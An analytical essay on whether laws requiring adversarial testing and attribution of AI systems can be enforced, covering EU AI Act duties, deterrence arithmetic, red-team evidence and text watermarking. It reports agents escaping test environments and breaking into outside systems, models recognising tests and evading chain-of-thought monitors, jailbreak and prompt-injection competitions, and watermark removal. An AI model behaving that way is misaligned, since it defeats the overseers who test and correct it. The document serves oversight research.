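# Could a legal mandate for adversarial testing and attribution of AI systems be enforced?

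## What would such a mandate require, and what does enforcing it involve?

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that its developer finds the weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. Attribution means linking an AI system's output or action to the model behind it and to the party responsible. Legislators have begun to require both practices by law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes duties to test the most capable models and to mark AI-generated content. Whether anyone can enforce such duties is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the two. A regulator can find out fairly easily that a company ran a test, but may have great trouble judging whether the test was any good. A missing label is easy to see if someone already knows that a machine made the content.

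### Testing by attack

Red-teaming began in military exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for simulated attacks on a system, according to *AVISE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the security of AI. An attack on an AI model is often just a conversation. To find flaws before a thief does, a bank about to launch a customer-service chatbot might pay someone to pose as a customer and try to get it to reveal another person's balance.

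*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the testers may be the company's own staff or independent outsiders, and testing should happen particularly before the model's first release. Article 55 does not specify a minimum number of attacks, which failures to look for, or a pass mark.

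Skipping adversarial tests can expose a developer to liability even where no statute requires them. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI harms, treats a failure to red-team as possible evidence that a developer fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect in a negligence case. But a negligence case normally requires that someone has already been harmed, while a mandate lets an authority act before that happens.

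### Attribution of content, of models and of agents' actions

The word attribution covers three tasks, and a legislature could demand any of them without the others.

The most familiar kind of attribution is attribution of content, such as establishing whether a picture of a flooded high street came from a camera or an image generator. The usual method is to mark AI-generated content with a visible label, attached metadata or a hidden watermark. OpenAI, for example, embeds metadata in DALL·E 3 images using C2PA, an industry standard that makes tampering with the record evident. *AI Identity* (2026), which describes this practice, lists two laws that require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content, Article 50 of the AI Act and California's SB 942.

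Model lineage means which earlier model a given model was built or copied from. Suppose a start-up sells a legal-advice model as its own work, and a customer notices that it makes the same odd mistakes as a well-known open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies which modify or fine-tune a model (train it further for some purpose) become providers themselves only in exceptional cases. A regulator may therefore need to know which model the start-up's product came from, and how much it has changed since, to determine who is legally required to test it.

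The third task is to attribute an agent's action. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send messages, browse websites or run code. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as working out, from an observed interaction, which operator deployed the agent. One example is a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. The recipient sees every message but cannot tell which company hosts the model or whose account is running it. The hosting company has logs tied to accounts but no efficient way to find this conversation in them. Evidence was also divided between two companies in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI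 separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, but nobody knew where the attack came from until the two investigations connected.

Finding an account may also not identify the culprit. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, defines accountability as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, meaning a person or company that can answer for it in court. It concedes that this principal may be a front, a real legal person but not the one responsible.

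### Hard law and soft law as a range

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which consists of binding rules backed by courts or penalties, from soft law, which consists of codes, standards, pledges and guidance that a company can ignore without penalty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) breaks this distinction into three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the people it covers. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties such as courts and agencies have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. A statutory cap on emissions of a pollutant is high on all three.

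Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was binding and precise, but its signatories delegated little authority. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, is binding and rather vague, with strong courts to work out what it means. Abbott and colleagues rank that combination almost level with full hard law and describe it as a common and effective response to uncertainty. Article 55 has a similar combination. "State of the art" is vague, but the duty is binding, and the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice have the authority to define the phrase. They may lack the time to do so, however. European competition law also started out imprecise, and its case law and regulation took years to accumulate, while testing methods for AI can go out of date much faster than that.

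At the soft end lies Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which American developers may volunteer unreleased models for federal review.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, note that legal positivists reject the idea of a range and hold that a rule is either binding or it isn't. That is surely the right view for a judge deciding whether to uphold a fine, but the range is more useful for explaining how rules change. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, with their IT budgets at stake. Ohio and several other states then wrote it into safe harbours, rules that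 protect a firm from some liability if it follows a named standard. The framework is still voluntary for most private companies, but those that ignore it may forgo this protection.

Much of AI governance is still not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 requirements that used the word "must" and found that most of them were not in binding law. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own.

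A law's hardness, though, describes the rule itself, not whether people obey or enforce it, so a legislature can pass a hard law that nobody enforces. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition, because including it would rule out asking whether harder law produces more compliance. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) likewise assess legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation.

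### Five conditions of enforcement

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests three questions for judging whether an AI rule is enforceable: whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. It adds that ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction. Separating proof from observation and adding repair as the last condition gives five conditions.

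1. **The authority can identify who owes the duty.** For testing this is fairly easy, since few companies build the most capable models and the European Commission requires them to notify it when they know they are developing one. Attribution has a circular problem: the operator of an anonymous agent may owe a duty to identify it, and only compliance with that duty would reveal who the operator is.
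2. **Someone can notice a breach.** A test that never happened leaves no trace outside the company. Where compliance is hard to observe, Curl and Rozenshtein write, enforcement depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and catch less.
3. **The authority can prove the breach.** Suspicion won't survive an appeal. For a fine under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.
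4. **The sanction is credible.** An agency with the legal power, the expertise and the budget must be willing to impose it, on a defendant who is within reach and able to pay.
5. **Someone can correct the fault.** A provider can run a missing test late. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can require it to reduce a risk or ask it to withdraw or recall a model. Recall does little about copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a label added to a fake photograph a week late reaches few of the people it fooled.

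Curl and Rozenshtein warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight, or burdens the companies that comply while bad actors ignore it.

Attribution is both a duty that needs enforcing and a tool for enforcing other duties. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain why some laws need inspectors and prosecutors. Victims who know who harmed them can sue, so the state can leave much of the enforcement to them, but when victims don't know, society may have to rely on public investigation. The customer who is harassed by a retention agent doesn't know who is responsible, and could sue if there were a working trace to the operator.

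### Process duties and outcome duties

What the authority has to prove depends on whether the law imposes a process duty or an outcome duty. A process duty requires a provider to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the result. An outcome duty requires a stated result. For example, it might require a model to refuse 99% of the requests on an official list of dangerous ones. The adversarial testing clause in Article 55 creates a process duty. A provider that attacks its model competently, finds a serious weakness and documents it has complied with that clause, although other parts of the article also require it to mitigate the risk.

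To punish a breach of an outcome duty, the regulator needs access to the model, an agreed measurement and a result below the required threshold. It doesn't need to know what happened inside the company. For a process duty, almost all the evidence is inside the company, such as plans, logs, emails and the test report, though the case is simple if there is no report.

Enforcement stops being simple when the company has tested badly. If a provider's staff spend one afternoon typing obvious requests into a model and then file a report, the provider has conducted and documented adversarial testing. To show a breach, the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art was at the time, and then that the testing fell short of it. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same burden under fault-based liability, where the authority must determine the proper standard of behaviour and then whether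 the defendant met it, whereas under strict liability it need only measure the harm.

The main reason not to write pass marks into the mandate is that nobody knows yet where to set them. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) considers fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and argues for management-based regulation, in which firms must run their own systems for finding and controlling risks. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would start with principles under close oversight and move towards rules over time, partly because they assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. If regulators turn out to be poor at both, the case for starting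 with principles is much weaker.

Attribution duties are often closer to outcome duties. For example, an inspector with the right software can check whether an image file carries a readable mark without visiting the company. But a duty to keep records of a model's training, or logs of an agent's actions, is a process duty, and the evidence is inside the firm.

### When a penalty deters

The economics of the fourth condition goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, in its modern form, to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. The penalty therefore deters only if

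chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion could save $300 million by skipping its adversarial tests, mostly by releasing a model sooner. If it were caught, it would be fined 3% of turnover, the AI Act's ceiling for a company of this size, or $1.5 billion. For the fine to deter the company, the chance of being caught and fined must exceed 20% ($300 million divided by $1.5 billion). At 10%, the expected fine is $150 million, so the company gains $150 million on average by cheating.

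But 3% is a maximum, and actual fines may be much lower. The chance the regulator needs rises quickly as the fine shrinks:

| Fine as a share of turnover | Fine | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| 2% | $1 billion | 30% |
| 1% | $500 million | 60% |
| 0.5% | $250 million | Even certainty is not enough |

Mistakes by the authority raise the required chance of investigation further. Polinsky and Shavell show that clearing a guilty firm weakens deterrence by lowering the expected fine for cheating, and that punishing an innocent one weakens it by reducing the benefit of complying. In effect, the fine shrinks by the sum of the two error rates. If the authority wrongly clears 30% of the cheats it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the honest firms, the $1.5 billion fine deters only as much as a $900 million fine imposed without error. Deterring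 the company then requires a chance of investigation above 33%. Errors on this scale are plausible where the dispute is over the quality of a test.

Becker himself concluded that the state can save money by setting fines very high and catching few offenders. A regulator whose maximum fine is fixed by statute cannot do this. The advice may be bad anyway, since certainty of punishment deters far more than severity, according to the criminological research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite. They infer that spending on monitoring and detection may deter more than heavier penalties.

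The formula leaves out several things that make the effective penalty larger than the fine. A developer could lose customers if it is publicly found to have skipped its safety tests, whatever the fine. An order to take a model off the European market might cost far more than 3% of turnover. Personal liability also matters, because an executive may be willing to risk the shareholders' $1.5 billion but not their own money or career.

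The opposite problem is the judgment-proof firm, which has too little money to pay the penalty. A $1.5 billion fine deters a start-up with $40 million in assets no more than a $40 million fine would, yet the start-up may be able to release a model that does far more than $40 million in damage. Polinsky and Shavell point out that penalties for a dangerous act can be lower than penalties for the harm itself and still deter equally well, because the act leads to harm only some of the time. It therefore makes sense to penalise such firms for skipping a test rather than wait for a disaster, provided the regulator can find out that they skipped it.

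## Can a regulator tell whether a model has been adequately tested?

Judging the quality of a developer's tests is hard, partly because the records are often poor. A law can require better records, but even with good ones, a failed attack is weak evidence that the next attack will fail.

### The steps of an exercise and the records they leave

In the three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the outside evaluator SecureBio tested whether the model would help with biological misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates and figures to follow the testing from start to finish.

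Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and what they would want from it. SecureBio's covered biological misuse, while a bank's might describe a thief seeking account details. This choice affects every later test result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that testing a banking chatbot with attacks unrelated to banking will give misleading results. Testers record the threat model in a written plan, and an inspector should check its date, because a developer who writes the plan after seeing the results can leave out whatever went badly.

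The testers then need access to more than the finished product. SecureBio received several versions of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get, one had no biological safeguards, and in another OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous biology requests. One benchmark consisted of requests for help in evading safety checks on DNA orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, but the version without classifiers refused only 2.1%. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused 100%, so the model itself had almost stopped refusing these requests. A tester with access only to the finished product would have missed this change, because the classifiers still blocked every request.

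The access agreement and the developer's server logs record which versions the testers used. An inspector also needs proof that the tested version is the one being sold. OpenAI supplied a second version without classifiers eleven days after the first, and the two versions gave opposite results.

A regulator could also check who attacked the model and how much effort they made, using contracts, qualifications, time sheets and logs of every attempt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. An inspector could confirm all of this in an afternoon. The attackers' skill is harder to confirm, because an expert and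 a novice can both produce eight hours of log entries.

Scoring the results then takes more judgement than it seems to. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Counting them as failures would have made the same model look less dangerous. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls OpenAI's scoring a defensible choice about which kind of error to prefer, but objects that OpenAI's document presents it like any technical detail. Developers also make plain mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised a staff survey on how much research its model could automate, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

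An inspector who has the transcripts and the scoring rules can rescore a sample. Rerunning the attacks is less conclusive, because language models give varying answers to the same input and the success rate can differ between sessions. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an auditor may not be able to reproduce a reported rate, and they suggest averaging over many runs. If a regulator gets 3% where the developer reported 2%, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the developer lied.

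The last steps are the fix and the retest. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after receiving access. On 6 November OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. These before-and-after results are the best record an inspector could get, since they show that someone found a fault and that a change followed. They are weaker evidence that the fault has gone, because a developer can train a model to refuse the requests on a benchmark it has already seen. For the same reason, it matters when a developer wrote its tests. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

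All of this assumes the developer can find its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Having to hand over its records helped the company find an incident its own search had missed. With so many transcripts, an inspector will have to rely on samples and on AI to do most of the reading.

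### Results depend on effort

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI timed its own experts as they looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, an improvement that UK Tech News (2025) reported as roughly 40-fold. The UK government also said that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, and that protection varied between companies.

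If the institute had given its experts only four hours with each model, they would have broken the first almost at once and found nothing in the second. A report on the second model saying "no universal jailbreak found" would have been accurate, but such a statement is almost meaningless without the number of hours spent and some idea of who did the testing. Even seven hours is very little compared with the month a real attacker could have.

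Safeguards can weaken from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported regressions in jailbreak resistance, which led OpenAI to adjust what its new models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judged that the adjustment only partly solved the problem. A regulator therefore can't assume that test results for one model apply to its successor.

Public competitions show what very large testing efforts can find. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited anyone to attack AI agents on its website for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. In one case, a medical assistant disclosed another patient's records. Gray Swan's researchers then turned the best attacks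 into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. A tester who stopped after five attempts per scenario could have passed many of these models.

A follow-up competition focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers gave the models random names so that participants would not pick targets by reputation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least.

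Two features of that competition would matter to anyone using its figures in an enforcement case. Participants could watch an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so many failures never became submissions. A success rate per submission would therefore make the same model look much worse than a rate per attempt. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most models, to be fair to those that lack it, so the figures describe configurations that many customers don't use.

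Gray Swan has since held the event regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. The partners include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models) and several large developers. A regulator could use a series like this to compare models under the same conditions, which it can't do with tests that each developer designs for itself.

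### What a clean result is worth

Even the most resistant model in the 2026 competition failed once in 200 attempts. Another developer might report no failures at all, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated from the number of attempts.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of getting through *N* tries without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a clean run is reasonable evidence against it. For 3,000 clean tries:

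(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%.

A model that fails on only 0.1% of hostile requests still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of failing at least once in 1,000 such requests. A popular model can receive that many very quickly.

| Clean tries in testing | 95% upper bound per try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
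| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The last column shows the worst case, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. To bring the worst-case chance of even one successful attack down to 1%, a developer needs about 300 test attempts without a success for every attack it expects. For a model that faces 1,000 attacks, that is 300,000 attempts, which automated testing makes affordable. For a model that faces a million attacks, it is 300 million.

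The calculation also makes the developer's evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the 3,000 tries are independent. Testers tend to produce many variations on a few ideas. If the 3,000 tries are really 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and the rewordings of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 30 tries than to 3,000. The upper bound is then about 10% per idea.

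Real attackers are a bigger problem for the inference, because they adapt. The formula treats each attack as a random draw from the same pool that the testers used, but attackers modify attempts that almost worked, then repeat and share the ones that succeed. If one type of attack in 10,000 gets through, a random sample of 3,000 will miss it 74% of the time. Once somebody finds it, the success rate for everyone who hears about it jumps from 0.01% to nearly 100%. An attacker may not even need to search, since in the 2025 competition, attacks on one model often worked on others.

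This is a good reason to prefer AISI's measure, hours of expert effort before the first break, to a count of failed attempts. AISI's measure allows for attackers who learn from their failures. But attackers increasingly use AI, so a figure in human hours may go out of date even if the model never changes.

### Models that recognise a test

In the tests described so far, the model is a passive target. Other tests examine what a model does of its own accord, such as whether it will sabotage its user's work when it has the opportunity. These are tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intended. They become unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

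According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

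The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. One common way to detect evaluation awareness is to search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already did. If written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, a fall in the measured rate could mean that the model notices tests less often, or only that it writes about them less often.

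How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test and how it then behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests at random, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.59%, which is low but still useful. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests won't help, because they all have the same bias. Recognition is also unlikely to be random, because the scenarios that probe for the worst behaviour are often the most contrived and so may be the easiest to recognise.

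A model that recognises a test can behave more recklessly because it believes that nothing in the test is real. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An inspector therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

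Developers admit that their tests may miss failures. OpenAI's September amendment to the GPT-6 Astra card states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of that summer, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) had already warned in March that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had not caught.

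Tests for misuse are less affected by a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the model has failed whether or not it detected the test, so only passing results are in doubt.

### What METR could not conclude

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In October, METR published a review of that argument by three of its staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It is the closest thing so far to an outside inspector's opinion on whether a developer has done enough to rule out a dangerous fault.

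Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

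Some of the reasons concern access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

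Nobody has a reliable method for showing that a capable model is not misaligned, and better access would not have changed that. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is therefore premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to do well on the benchmark.

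Arguments that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also become outdated quickly. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

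A second pair of METR documents shows that more access can bring a reviewer much closer to a finding a regulator could act on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data that Anthropic shared. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. This time it also disagreed with the company on a specific point, finding it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

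According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so the public can't check it. A regulator with a legal right to the documents could read the redacted evidence, which makes the redactions a smaller obstacle to enforcement than to public trust. But METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a company's lawyers could argue for whichever one favored the company.

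### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed published red-teaming exercises and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in which system the testers attacked, who took part, what resources they had, and what the developer did with the results. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could be valuable, but they argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk, as some companies and officials did, verged on security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

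This was a fair description of practice in 2024, and the main facts in this section support it. A developer that said "We red-teamed the model" could have tested it for 10 minutes or seven hours, with the classifiers on or off, using experts or whoever was available. A law that requires adversarial testing without specifying these details encourages developers to do as little as possible.

A regulator can specify and check most of the differences that Feffer and colleagues listed. Their paper ended with a set of questions for people planning an exercise. Some evaluators now go further. SecureBio, for example, reviewed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. A legal minimum might require 200 hours by testers with stated qualifications, access to a version with the outer safeguards switched off, full logs, and a retest of every serious finding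 with requests the developer has not seen. If a company claims 200 hours and its logs contain 40, the regulator can prove its case without any theory of what makes a model safe.

Martino Lena proposes something similar for choices that can't be expressed as a number. The EU's AI Office would publish a list of the judgement calls developers make, such as how to score refusals and when to stop testing, and each developer would have to disclose what it chose. Developers would still make the choices, but the Office could see which companies were consistent outliers and ask them why.

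If a regulator sets minimums for testing, companies will tend to do exactly what is required, which is the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues warned of. The minimums would also need constant revision. A four-hour minimum would have been ample for the first model in AISI's comparison but useless for the second, six months later. Hours also don't measure the testers' skill, which a regulator could measure more directly by giving a testing team a model with a planted weakness and timing how long the team takes to find it.

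This would establish that competent people made a serious attempt to break the model and that the developer dealt with what they found, which is roughly what a process duty asks for. It would not establish that the model is safe, and a regulator that said it did would be giving false assurance. The approach works best for misuse, where a successful attack is easy to recognise and the effort testers spend is a reasonable guide to how well the model resists attack. A legislature can specify much less for misalignment, because 200 hours of testing may be weak evidence if the model detects that it is being tested.

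## Can an output, a model or an agent's action be traced to its source?

An inspector can check whether a company marks its images by generating a thousand of them and looking for the mark. Tracing a single image to its source is much harder, because the investigator has only that image, and someone may have altered it to hide its origin. Models and agents present the same difficulty. So evidence good enough to check a company's routine practice may be too weak to prove a single disputed case.

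### Signed metadata

C2PA, the standard OpenAI uses for DALL·E 3 images, attaches a signed record to a file. The program that creates an image writes a short statement of what made the image and when. It also computes a hash of the image, a string of characters that changes completely if a single pixel changes, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised authority shows whose key it is. If the hash no longer matches the image, the image has changed since the program signed the record.

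A valid signature is strong evidence of who signed the file. Courts already accept digital signatures on contracts, and nobody has a practical way to forge one without the private key. A signature is weaker evidence that the signed statement is true. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image-signing service after a photographer got a Z6III camera to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

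The bigger weakness is that metadata is easily lost. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata, and many websites strip it from uploads, so missing metadata doesn't show whether AI made an image. Intact metadata usually identifies the company whose software made the image, but not the customer who typed the prompt. An investigator needs the company's account logs to find that person.

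### A watermark in the choice of words

Text loses its metadata as soon as someone pastes it into an email, so researchers hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) and then picks one. Before each pick, the method uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and makes the green words slightly more likely. The split changes at every step, so a reader doesn't notice the pattern. A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words without access to the model.

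People who don't know the key will use green words only by chance. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a human text of *T* words should contain about γ*T* green words, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1−γ)). The detector measures how many standard deviations the actual count *g* lies above that:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1−γ))

With 200 words and γ = 0.5, a human text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 140 green words has a z-score of 40/7.1, or about 5.7, which roughly one human text in 100 million would reach by chance. If someone rewrites the text and the green count falls to 112, the z-score drops to about 1.7, which about one human text in 22 would reach by chance.

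Length matters as well as the strength of the pattern, because z grows with the square root of the number of words. The table includes a short watermarked text and a long rewritten one, each with the same proportion of green words as its counterpart in the example. The last column uses the normal approximation.

| Text | Words | Green words | z | Human texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
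| Watermarked | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million |
| Watermarked, short | 50 | 35 | 2.8 | About 1 in 400 |
| Rewritten | 200 | 112 | 1.7 | About 1 in 22 |
| Rewritten, long | 1,200 | 672 | 4.2 | About 1 in 60,000 |

A detector that flags everything above z = 4 will wrongly flag about 32 human texts in a million, or about 3,200 in a scan of 100 million. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many watermarked texts are also in the scan. If there are a million and the detector catches 90% of them, 99.6% of its flags are correct. If there are only 1,000, it catches 900 of them alongside the 3,200 false flags, so nearly four flags in five are wrong. A prosecutor who picked a defendant from such a scan would need other evidence. The same score is much stronger evidence when investigators already suspected the author and tested a single text.

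These error rates assume that each word is an independent draw, which isn't quite true. If a text repeats one phrase forty times, any chance match with the watermark is repeated too, so a well-designed detector counts the phrase only once. The method also requires the model to have some choice of words. A model reciting a statute has almost none, so its output may carry no detectable watermark.

### Removing and forging the mark

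Rewriting weakens a text watermark but does not always destroy it. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The detector could still recognise the watermark after seeing 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. This is useful for checking long reports, but most social media posts are far shorter. Image watermarks have done badly against determined attackers. At a 2024 competition run by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team removed over 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

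Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. They assume that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still good, and can make small random changes that often leave it good. The attacker changes the output a little, keeps the change if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. Most good answers must be unmarked, or the detector would often flag innocent people, so the attacker very probably ends up with an unmarked one. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as strong as the one that wrote the original, since judging an essay is easier than writing it.

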